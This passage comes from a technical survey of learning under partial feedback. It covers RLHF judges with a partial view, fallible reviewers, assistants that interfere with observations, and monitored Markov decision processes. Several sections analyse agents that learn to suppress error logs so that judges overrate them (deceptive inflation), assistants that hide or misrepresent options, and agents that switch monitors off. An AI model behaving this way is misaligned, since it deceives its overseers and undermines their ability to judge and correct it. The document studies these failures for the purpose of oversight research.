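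Hiding beats open logging whenever h is below 5/6. A more suspicious judge prevents the hiding but can't make the agent stop when it should. Stopping is the best policy if the chance of success is below one third, but a hidden attempt still looks better to the judge, because it leaves either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success. So when the chance is below one third but above zero, no value of h leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy.

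### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one. They measure the judge's average overestimate of the return, counting underestimates as zero, and the average underestimate, counting overestimates as zero.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises the average overestimate and also has a higher judged return.
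- A policy shows overjustification if it lowers the average underestimate but has a lower true return.

Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimate is 1.5. The needless installation in the second case is overjustification, because the agent gives up true return to avoid a false suspicion.

Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Take a truly best policy that RLHF would not select, and a policy that RLHF would select but that is not truly best. The selected policy then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is an identity:

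judged return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

The selected policy has a higher judged return but a lower true return than the best policy. It must therefore show at least one of the two failures, a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best policy's. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

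Deceptive inflation doesn't require the agent to conceal anything. In another example, an agent has installed Python and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library. The default setting logs only errors, so the log is the same whether the installation succeeds or the agent never attempts it. Compared with stopping, success is worth 5, failure −1, and success with a verbose log 4. If success and failure are equally likely, an attempt is worth 2 on average with the default setting and 1.5 with verbose logging.

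If the judge believes with probability 0.9 that a silent log means success, stopping looks worth 4.5, so the agent skips NumPy and gets the credit anyway. If the judge believes it with probability 0.1, stopping looks worth 0.5 and a quiet attempt looks worth −0.25, so the agent chooses verbose logging and gives up 0.5 to show that it did the work. The agent switches at a probability of 0.3. In simulations with a synthetic judge, trained agents switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and almost always did so in the NumPy example.

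### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF interprets the judge's comparisons incorrectly. A learner that knew the judge's beliefs could treat the value of a silent log as an average over what the judge thought might have happened. Lang and colleagues asked how much such a learner could infer from unlimited comparisons.

Two return functions fit the same votes exactly when they differ by a constant plus an element of

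ker B ∩ im Γ

Here B is the matrix of beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence. Its kernel, ker B, contains the changes to G that average to zero under each of the judge's beliefs. The set im Γ contains the return functions obtained by summing rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of these two sets the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the votes determine the return function up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

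In the CUDA example the ambiguity isn't zero. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. Suppose the judge considers both equally likely. The votes then reveal only the average of the two rewards for success. The true rewards of 10 and 10 fit, but so do 0 for success with open logging and 20 for success with suppressed errors. With even odds of success, the two readings recommend opposite policies:

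| Policy | Return if the rewards are 10 and 10 | Return if they are 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Log errors | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Hide errors | 3 | 8 |

The ambiguity vanishes in the NumPy example because rewards add up over states, even though the judge still can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. Other logs determine the return from installing Python and then stopping. The judge's value for the silent log is a known average of that return and the return from a quiet success, so the learner can solve for the latter.

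Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four settings with a synthetic judge whose beliefs the learner knew. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three settings. It failed in the CUDA example with even odds, where the remaining ambiguity led it to choose the policy that hides errors. The CUDA example with poor odds should in theory be ambiguous too, and they attribute the success there to luck.

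### The same condition as global observability

The ambiguity result has the same linear-algebra form as global observability. The comparison is a short derivation, not a published theorem.

| | Partial monitoring game | Judge with a partial view |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | outcome distribution q | return function G |
| What unlimited feedback reveals | S_a q for every action a | B·G, up to a constant |
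| What the learner needs | difference in loss between two actions | difference in return between two policies |
| When feedback determines it | every change in q that leaves all the symbols unchanged also leaves the loss difference unchanged | every change in G that leaves all the votes unchanged also leaves the return difference unchanged |

In both columns, the quantity the learner needs must be a weighted sum of the quantities the feedback reveals, with weights given by the witness function. In the CUDA example, no such weights exist for the difference between logging and hiding. The two possible sets of rewards, encoded as two outcomes, produce the same votes, so the game is hopeless. An agent that hides errors with probability x loses 0.5x per task under the true rewards and 9.5(1 − x) under the alternative. For any x, at least one of these losses is 0.475 or more, and collecting more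 votes doesn't lower that bound.

A nonzero ambiguity is not always this harmful. Global observability concerns only pairs of neighbouring actions, whereas zero ambiguity lets the learner recover the return of every sequence. If all the return functions that fit the votes have the same optimal policy, the learner does not need to determine which one is correct.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

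Judges also make mistakes when they can see everything, because they are tired or lack expertise. The results in this subsection are short derivations, not published theorems.

Suppose a coding agent can use method A or method B for each task, and a reviewer approves or rejects the result. For whichever method the agent uses, the four possibilities are:

| Result | Reviewer judges correctly | Reviewer errs |
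|---|---|---|
| Good | loss 0, sees "approved" | loss 0, sees "rejected" |
| Bad | loss 1, sees "rejected" | loss 1, sees "approved" |

If the reviewer's errors can depend on the case in unknown ways, the game is hopeless for the same reason as the routing game with a fallible strong model. "Approved" can mean either a good result or a bad one that the reviewer misjudged.

If method A succeeds on 80% of tasks and method B on 60%, but a reviewer catches every failure of A and only half of B's, both methods get 80% approval. The approval rates would be the same if the two methods' success rates and the reviewer's accuracy on them were swapped. An agent that can't tell these cases apart loses an average of at least 0.1 successes per task in one of them, or 100,000 over a million tasks. A limit on the reviewer's errors helps somewhat. If the reviewer misjudges at most 5% of each method's results,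 each approval rate is within 5 points of the true success rate, so a lead of more than 10 points in approval shows which method is better.

Learning becomes possible if the reviewer errs at the same rate ρ on every case, independently of the result and the method, and ρ is below 1/2. A method that succeeds with probability s then gets approval with probability

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)s

To estimate the loss without bias, the learner counts a rejection as (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) and an approval as −ρ/(1 − 2ρ). At ρ = 0.3, these values are 1.75 and −0.75. A good result is approved 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0. A bad result averages 1.

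The reviewer's errors multiply every difference between methods by 1 − 2ρ, so a difference of 10 points in success becomes 4 points in approval at ρ = 0.3. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many, which is 6.25 times at ρ = 0.3. That factor is exact for methods that succeed about half the time. It is larger for very reliable methods, because correct verdicts would hardly vary, while the reviewer's mistakes add noise.

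| Error rate ρ | Extra labels, success near 50% | Extra labels, success near 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 6.25 times | 29 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 127 times |

The exponent of T in the regret stays the same, so the game is still easy if the agent gets a verdict on every task at no added loss, and still hard if each verdict adds to its loss. At ρ = 0.3, worst-case regret rises by a factor of about 2.5 in the easy game and about 1.8 in the hard one.

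The learner doesn't need to know ρ to choose between A and B, because the better method still gets more approvals. It needs ρ to compare a method with an option whose loss it already knows, such as passing the task to a person at a loss of 0.25. If ρ is 0.3, an approval rate of 62% means the method succeeds 80% of the time, so the learner should keep using it. If ρ is 0.2, the same approval rate means 70% success, so the learner should pass the task on.

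### How reviewers err in practice

The evidence on real reviewers counts against a uniform error rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise agents. Users who must approve step after step develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve, so ρ rises over a session. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its unit tests. Trusting the tests concentrates errors on code that passes them but is still wrong. The error rate then depends on the case, and that dependence makes the game hopeless.

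Training can make that dependence worse. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand held the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people with limited time or competence into overrating the models' answers and programs. A designer who measures ρ before training can't assume the measurement still holds afterwards, since training on approvals favours whatever mistakes the reviewer misses.

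Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals become training data for the next system. They recommend designing interfaces that slow the user down at important points and rotating reviewers to protect their attention. In the game, these measures are meant to lower ρ and keep it steady.

### Modelling what the judge believes

Another remedy is to account for the judge's mistakes when interpreting the ratings, without correcting them. In Lang and colleagues' version, the designer must specify a probability for every sequence of states behind every log. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic and assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether code is simple or contains a security flaw.

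Each piece of work has a true strength on each feature, and the judge has beliefs about those strengths. The judge's values are a set of weights, one per feature. The true return is the weighted sum of the true strengths, and the rating is the weighted sum of the believed strengths. If the designer knows both sets of strengths, each rating gives a linear equation in the unknown weights.

In one of their examples, the features of a block of code are vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A reviewer rates four blocks, only one of which contains a vulnerability, and misses it. The weight of vulnerability in the return function therefore can't be inferred from the ratings. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one does.

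A fifth block, with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices, solves the problem. To add numbers to the example, suppose the reviewer rates this block −5 and gives a 3 to the otherwise similar block with the missed vulnerability. The weight of a vulnerability is then −8, so the learner can correct the 3 to −5 even though the reviewer still misses the flaw.

More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes whenever the true feature strengths of every possible piece of work are a weighted sum of the strengths the judge believed were present in the rated ones. Prior knowledge about the weights can replace some of the ratings. For instance, if the designer knows that two weights are equal and opposite, learning one of them is enough.

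The condition also requires the designer to know that the block contains a vulnerability and that the reviewer overlooked it, since otherwise the designer can't correct the rating of 3. The designer can therefore use the method to learn how bad a flaw is, but not to learn what happened. The method suits cases where a system can detect flaws reliably but lacks information about how much people mind them.

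The model of the judge need not be exact. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features also works if it can represent every pair of return function and ratings that the judge's own features can, and if it leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, since a linear map may be able to extract human concepts from them. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the judge's own, but the ratings then have to determine more weights. Their results are theoretical, and they leave experiments to later work.

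### Experts who can only rule answers out

A question may need more expertise than any one person has, but a specialist may still be able to rule out some wrong answers. A cardiologist, for example, can often exclude heart disease without knowing the right diagnosis. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such exclusions to measure an AI system's accuracy.

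Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out one wrong answer. Because the organiser picks at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

Let q be the share of complementary labels for which the system avoided the excluded answer. A system that is right always avoids it, and one that is wrong still avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). The accuracy is therefore

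A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. In partial monitoring terms, this calculation uses a witness function that equals 1 when the system avoids the excluded answer and −2 when it gives that answer. A wrong answer averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0.

Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary labels, so the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for the same precision, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this is 3.5 times as many with four possible answers and 11 times as many with ten. Yin and colleagues combined the two kinds of label in one estimate and used their estimates to guide an automated search for better AI agents.

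The formula works only if the specialist is chosen at random. If specialists could pick which answers to rule out, they would probably pick the obviously wrong ones. The system would avoid nearly all of these, so it would look more accurate than it is.

The estimate also depends on specialists never ruling out the right answer. If a share e of the complementary labels exclude the right answer, independently of whether the system got the question right, the estimate changes from A, the true accuracy, to A − e(KA − 1), where K is the number of possible answers. This result comes from a short derivation, not a published theorem. With e = 0.05 and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate falls to 69% with four possible answers and to 45% with ten. Dividing a question among more specialists therefore gives each one less to judge, but each mistake distorts the estimate more.

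### When the system controls what the judge sees

A fixed feedback matrix Φ can include hidden errors by giving "install and hide errors" its own row. The problem is that the entry in that row, the judge's reaction to a log that shows no errors, depends on how often the judge thinks the agent hides things.

In the CUDA example, suppose the agent always hides its errors, so every silent log hides a failure. A judge who finds this out raises h to 1 and values silence at −5, below the −4 for an open failure, so the agent learns to log its errors. Silent logs then disappear, and the judge gets no more evidence about what they mean. If h later drifts below 5/6, the agent again scores better by hiding errors. The same action with the same result can get different feedback at different times, and the classification theorem doesn't cover such a game.

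Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this situation as a game between a person and an assistant. Both share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and each may see things that the other can't. The assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action with the same effects would have given the person strictly more information.

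If the person knows the assistant's policy, their beliefs stay accurate on average even when the assistant interferes. Shared goals can also remove the incentive to hide errors. In one example, an installation succeeds half the time, and the person must decide whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the person's best choice is not to run the experiment, which gives a reward of 0. With a log, the person can run it only when the installation succeeded, which raises the expected reward to 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on.

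Emmons and colleagues nevertheless found three reasons for an assistant with the right goals to withhold information.

**The assistant knows something it can't say.** A person asks for a list of CUDA versions, and the assistant knows which ones are incompatible with other software on the machine. If it can't send a message, its best option is to delete those versions from the list, which interferes with what the person sees. If it can send messages reliably and without penalty, or knows nothing the person doesn't, at least one optimal pair of policies for the two of them involves no interference. The deletions count as interference only when each action is judged on its own, because someone who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies never interferes when the assistant's policy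 is judged as a whole.

**The assistant interferes to learn what the person prefers.** Two computers are available, both built around ordinary processors, and the assistant needs to know whether the person would rather have one with graphics processors. It makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, so that the person's choice reveals the preference. This is interference even in the broader sense, and it gives the person false information about the choice at hand. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the person can state the preference directly.

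**The person makes mistakes.** Suppose one of two command options is better, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With a full manual, the person knows the exact difference and earns 3.86 on average. With a short summary, the person knows only which option is better, expects a difference of 4, and earns 3.93 on average. The manual leads to a lower average because the person picks the worse option too often when the difference is small.

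A simulation measured how these considerations trade off. A person chooses among five products, and each product's value is the sum of one attribute that the person sees and one that the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products, which steers the choice but keeps the person from using what they know about the hidden ones. When the assistant had no information of its own, each product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more hiding products helped, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products and so making the choice itself.

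A deleted list entry looks the same whether the assistant removed it to help or to conceal a failure. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could show when they have withheld something and let users override that decision. A judge reading a log would then see one symbol when there was no error to report and another when an error was suppressed.

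## Agents that must act to be observed

The judges in the last section always gave a rating, even when they saw only part of the work. An agent that moves around a house or a factory can also affect whether it gets a rating at all. To get one, it may have to enter a room with a camera, wait for its owner to come home or switch on a sensor.

In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1.

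Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, added a second process called the monitor, which decides whether the agent sees its reward. Their example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors, but the owner is sometimes out and the sensors don't cover every room. The environment and the monitor each have states, actions and rewards:

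| | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| State | where the robot is, whether the floor is wet | whether the owner is home, which sensors work |
| Action | wash a dish, move to another room | ask for feedback, or don't |
| Reward | positive for clean dishes, negative for a spill | usually a small penalty for using the monitor |
| What the robot sees of the reward | the true value or ⊥, meaning "unobserved" | always the true value |

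The robot's goal is to maximise the sum of both rewards, including the environment rewards it doesn't see. The game with a fixed fee for seeing a reward is a special case, with one monitor state and two monitor actions.

### A spill that nobody sees

If the robot spills water while its owner is out, it sees ⊥ instead of the reward, but the spill still has a negative reward. The monitor affects only what the robot sees. The environment reward depends only on the environment's state and action, so a robot that has once seen the reward for a spill knows the reward for the same spill when nobody is home. If the designer merged the environment and the monitor into one process, "wet floor, owner home" and "wet floor, owner out" would be separate states, and the robot could learn that spilling is bad only when the owner is home.

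A designer might instead treat the owner's later complaint as a delayed penalty. But the water may dry before the owner returns, and the robot could learn to spill only where the owner doesn't look.

Treating ⊥ as a reward of zero also goes wrong. In one of Parisi and colleagues' examples, an agent moves between places A, B and C, and can ask to see its reward at no cost. A round trip between A and B has one reward of −10 and one of 2, while a round trip between B and C has −1 and 1. If the agent counts unobserved rewards as zero, it can make the negative ones vanish by not asking:

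| Round trip | True total | Apparent total if ⊥ counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | −8 | 2 |
| Between B and C | 0 | 1 |

The agent then chooses the trip that is worse by 8.

Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling ⊥ in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The agent had to reach a goal worth 1 on a nine-cell grid, and it lost 0.2 for each step on which it saw rewards. The second and third tasks added cells with a reward of −10. In the third, the agent could turn monitoring on or off only by walking to a button. The table shows whether the agent learned the best policy in each test. The result was the same in all 100 runs of a test.

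| Treatment of ⊥ | Ask, no penalties | Ask, with penalties | Button, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | no | no | no |
| Skip the update | no | no | no |
| Keep separate values for environment and monitor, maximise their sum | yes | yes | no |
| Keep separate values, choose the environment action first | yes | yes | no |
| Fill in the average reward seen before for the same environment state and action | yes | yes | yes |

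The agent that skipped updates learned to navigate only while monitored, and moved at random when the monitor was off. The two methods with separate values failed in the button task because a single step affects both rewards. For example, the agent that chose its environment action first never made the detour to switch the monitor off.

The successful method's reward model is a table of average observed rewards. With noisy rewards, the method took up to twice as long as an agent that always saw its reward. Parisi and colleagues prove that it finds an optimal policy if the agent keeps exploring and three conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach every combination of states from every other, every environment reward must be visible under some state and action of the monitor, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

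### Solvable and unsolvable processes

Some rewards may never be visible, for instance those earned in a cellar with no sensor. Parisi and colleagues call two monitored processes indistinguishable if they produce the same observations with the same probabilities whatever the agent does. A process is solvable if a single policy is optimal in every process indistinguishable from it.

These categories roughly match the classes of partial monitoring games. The comparison is a short derivation, not a published theorem.

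| Monitored process | Closest class of game |
|---|---|
| Solvable | globally observable, so trivial, easy or hard |
| Unsolvable, with some rewards visible | hopeless |
| Unsolvable, with no environment reward ever visible | hopeless, with no informative action |

Parisi and colleagues use "hopeless" only for the last row, which is a narrower meaning than the word has in partial monitoring. In the case in the middle row, the agent can still learn to avoid policies that are bad whatever the invisible rewards are.

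Solvability also depends on the actual rewards, while a game's class depends on every possible outcome. Suppose an agent chooses between a visible option and one whose reward it can never see, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the visible option's reward is 1, nothing can beat it, so the process is solvable. The same choice is hopeless as a game, because the visible option's reward could have been 0.5, which the hidden option might beat.

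### The three doors

For unsolvable processes, Parisi and colleagues suggested assuming the worst. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents the first algorithm designed to do this. The paper defines the minimax-optimal policy as the one that would be optimal if every reward the agent can never see had the lowest possible value.

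In their example, redrawn here with doors, the agent chooses the left, middle or right door. The middle door leads to gold bars and the right door to a snake. The left door leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees the result of choosing it. The values below come from their later experiments.

| Door | If the left door hides a chest | If it hides a snake | What the agent sees |
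|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −10 | ⊥ |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The worst case for the left door is −10, so the minimax-optimal policy always takes the middle door, even if the left one hides the chest. Rustichini's form of regret for hopeless games uses the same kind of worst-case benchmark.

The agent doesn't know at the start which rewards are permanently invisible. Because the monitor may work only some of the time, the agent can't distinguish a reward it hasn't seen yet from one it will never see. If the monitor shows a reward on 5% of visits, the agent has a 36% chance of not seeing it in 20 visits, and needs about 90 visits to bring that chance below 1%. An agent that assumes the worst about unseen rewards too soon will therefore avoid options it could have learned about.

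### Why optimism isn't enough

Optimistic algorithms explore well when rewards are visible, because each observed reward either confirms a high estimate or lowers it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show how optimism fails when the agent must act to see its rewards.

Their agent starts in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button has a cost. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it sees no reward, its estimates don't change, and it makes the same choice in every later episode. Optimism fails in the game with a fee for a similar reason.

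Their algorithm, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, bases exploration on visits instead of rewards. At each step t, it does the following.

1. It finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, and makes this its goal.
2. It divides log t by the number of times it has tried that combination.
3. If the result is above a threshold, it heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

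To navigate, the agent learns a separate value function for each state-action pair, with a reward of 1 for reaching that pair. The agent can always see this artificial reward, so the monitor can't interfere with navigation. Under the same three conditions as before, the agent tries every pair infinitely often but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring, and its behaviour converges to an optimal policy.

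The experiments tested six methods in eight small environments, each with full visibility and with five kinds of monitor, with 100 runs per test. With one monitor, four experts took turns at random and the agent had to call the one who was available. With another, the agent had to take a sequence of costly actions in the right order before it could see any reward. Directed exploration was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors. It had no significant advantage in River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward.

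The experimenters tested the learned policy separately, so these scores leave out what the agent lost while learning. On an empty grid of 36 cells, the agent lost 0.2 each time it saw a reward. It saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps and so lost about 1,500, although an episode could earn at most 1. It was also still exploring when training ended. With five movements and the choice of whether to ask, the grid has 360 combinations of state and action. A short calculation shows that, at the threshold of 0.01, the agent would need about 470,000 steps before it first stopped exploring. The method is therefore better suited to a training period in which mistakes and questions do little harm than to learning in deployment.

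### Monitored MBIE-EB, step by step

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, explores more selectively. It extends model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), an older algorithm that estimates rewards and the effects of actions and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The new version has three parts.

**Optimism about the uncertain.** The agent keeps separate estimates for the environment reward, the monitor reward and the way actions change the states. Each has its own bonus, so the agent plans with

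estimated environment reward + β_e/√n_e + estimated monitor reward + β_m/√n_m + β/√n

Here n_e counts how often the agent has seen the reward for this environment state and action, n_m how often it has taken this monitor action in this monitor state, and n how often it has tried the whole combination. The constants β_e, β_m and β control how strongly the agent favors options it is uncertain about. If the agent can never see a particular reward, n_e stays at zero and this preference never weakens.

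While n_e is zero, the agent therefore replaces the first two terms with the lowest possible reward. This stops the agent from endlessly returning to the left door, but it would also keep the agent away from any reward it has not seen yet.

**A second learner that forces observation.** In some episodes, the agent ignores its task and follows a different objective, which rewards it for seeing environment rewards it has never seen. If it has tried a combination n times without seeing the reward, it assumes that its chance of success could be as high as

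1 − e^(−b/n)

where b sets the confidence level. At b = 3, which corresponds to about 95% confidence, the assumed chance is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent thus keeps trying for a while and then turns to more promising places. A further bonus draws it to combinations whose effects on the states are uncertain.

Before each episode, the agent checks whether it has used enough episodes for observation. If it hasn't, it uses this one to observe. Otherwise, it pursues its task using the pessimistic estimates. In the experiments, the required number of observation episodes grew as the base-1.005 logarithm of the total number of episodes, so observation took up almost all of the first 1,460 episodes but only about 1,850 of the first 10,000.

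Kazemipour and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm to test whether it needed them. Optimism alone worked when every reward was visible at least sometimes, but otherwise the agent kept visiting the invisible rewards. Pessimism without forced observation worked when the monitor was fully reliable, because one visit then showed whether a reward was visible. It failed when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time.

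### How many steps the agent needs

Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored process. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal one in all but about

|S| · |A| · H / (ρ · ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest chance, above zero, of seeing an environment reward. Rewards that the agent can never see don't count towards ρ, so the bound also covers unsolvable processes.

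This form of the bound applies when 1/ρ is larger than the number of states. Otherwise, learning how actions change the states takes longer than learning the rewards, and |S| replaces 1/ρ. With 100 states, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.05 leaves the bound unchanged, while lowering it to 0.001 makes the bound ten times as large. Some dependence on 1/ρ is unavoidable because, even with a single state, an agent that sees 5% of its rewards needs about 20 times as many tries as one that sees them all.

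The bound is far too loose for planning a deployment. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the last factor alone is ten billion. The bound can also be roughly compared with regret, using a short derivation that is not a published theorem. Over T steps, the total shortfall in value is at most on the order of εT + 1/ε³. If the designer sets ε near T^(−1/4) to minimize this, the shortfall is at most about T^(3/4). Hard games allow T^(2/3), so a better algorithm or a better proof may exist.

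### Results on the benchmarks

Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm with Directed Exploration-Exploitation on 48 combinations of environment and monitor from the earlier paper. Their algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five. One clear improvement was on River Swim, where directed exploration had gained little.

Every reward in those 48 tasks is visible under some condition, so the experimenters built another grid, Bottleneck, to test pessimism. It contains a chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake at −10 and several cells whose rewards the agent never sees. A button turns on monitoring, which reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 per step. The new algorithm found the minimax-optimal policy both when the monitor always worked and when it showed only 5% of rewards, though it took much longer in the second case. When the experimenters told the agent in advance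 how the 5% monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps.

Directed exploration failed in Bottleneck because its initial guesses for all rewards were random values near zero, and it could never correct them for the invisible cells. The comparison therefore partly reflects the starting values. Kazemipour and colleagues note that directed exploration also eventually reaches the minimax-optimal policy if its guesses start at −10, though their own algorithm still learned faster in tests with that setting. They also tuned their algorithm's bonuses by hand for each environment, but took the settings for directed exploration from the earlier paper.

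The invisible cells in Bottleneck have a reward of −10, so assuming the worst is correct there. The experiment shows that the algorithm can be cautious, but not how much reward it loses by being cautious when the assumption is wrong.

Both algorithms store a separate count for every state and action, which limits them to small problems. In the tasks where monitoring reduces the agent's reward, an agent following the best policy eventually stops asking or switches the monitor off. This does no harm while the rewards stay the same, but the robot gets no sign if its owner's wishes change.

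### When the monitor tells only part of the truth

The guarantees for all of these methods require a truthful monitor. An untruthful one could show a reward of zero every time, and the agent would learn nothing. Smaller distortions also matter. In the example with places A, B and C, a monitor that limits all rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the two round trips look equally good, although one is worse by 8.

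A human owner can easily break the condition. If the robot pushes a rug over a puddle and the owner praises the tidy floor, the monitor has reported a positive reward for a bad action. Because the environment and monitor are separate, the robot can apply an observed reward to every situation in which nobody is watching, even when that reward is false.

A monitor can also mislead while reporting only true values. Suppose the robot loads the dishwasher correctly 90% of the time, and the owner comments on every failure but on only one success in ten. Failures then make up 10% of all attempts and praised successes 9%, so the robot, averaging only the attempts that drew comments, estimates its success rate at 47%. The estimate is wrong because the owner's decision to comment depends on the result. Parisi and colleagues' definition of truthfulness allows this, but Kazemipour and colleagues' formal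 definition rules it out by requiring the rewards the agent sees to have the same average as all the rewards for that state and action. Ratings of AI systems by users who choose whether to respond probably fail this stricter test.

### Guessing rewards from similar states

People usually expect a spill in an unwatched room to be as bad as a spill anywhere else. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, gave an agent a similar ability to generalize by replacing the table of average rewards with a neural network.

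Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a grid of 100 cells. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. A table for this task would need to cover more than 10^18 states. In the first test, the robot could ask to see a reward, losing 0.2 each time. With the reward network, it quickly learned to water well and stopped asking. A robot that counted unobserved rewards as zero kept asking all the time, and one that ignored unobserved rewards asked whenever it watered a plant.

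In the second test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This process is unsolvable by the formal definition, because the robot's observations are consistent with watering being bad on the right. The robot nevertheless watered plants about equally well in both halves. The network behaved as if a plant's reward depended on how the plant looks and not on where it stands. Adding this assumption to a partial monitoring game would remove columns from the matrices, which can make a hopeless game learnable.

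The assumption failed in the third test, where the right half also contained cacti and watering one gave a reward of −1. Cacti had a different code from other plants in the robot's input, but the robot had never observed the reward for watering one, and it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Networks trained this way tend to disagree about unfamiliar objects. Their "k-of-N" method repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the policy using the k networks that predict the lowest reward for it. Lowering k from N, which adds no caution, to 1 makes the robot much more cautious. This time the robot could see the rewards for plants and cacti in the left half, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant. The table shows the average number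 of waterings per episode over 30 runs. The last row is for the new kind of plant that the robot watered most.

| Plant | One network | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, unmonitored half | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Most of the drop in the last row, from 4.01 to 1.23, comes from using many networks without any extra caution. That drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the single network runs from 0.81 to 8.02. The last three columns show the effect of caution more clearly. Between 10-of-10 and 1-of-10, watering fell 39% for the new plant and about 12% for ordinary plants. Robots hardly ever watered the other new kinds under any policy.

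The method depends on the networks disagreeing. If all 500 made the same mistake about a new plant, the most cautious policy would make it too. The robot in the first test also began to perform worse and to ask for monitoring again after about six million training steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling warn against relying on such methods alone and say that the methods should complement human judgement.

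### The price of caution

In the half-monitored room, the neural network's guess was right about the plants but wrong about the cacti. A strictly minimax-optimal robot would avoid the cacti but also neglect the four plants on the right. It has never seen a reward for anything in that half, including standing still, so it would assume a loss of 1 for every step there and stay out. This comparison and the calculations below are short derivations, not published results.

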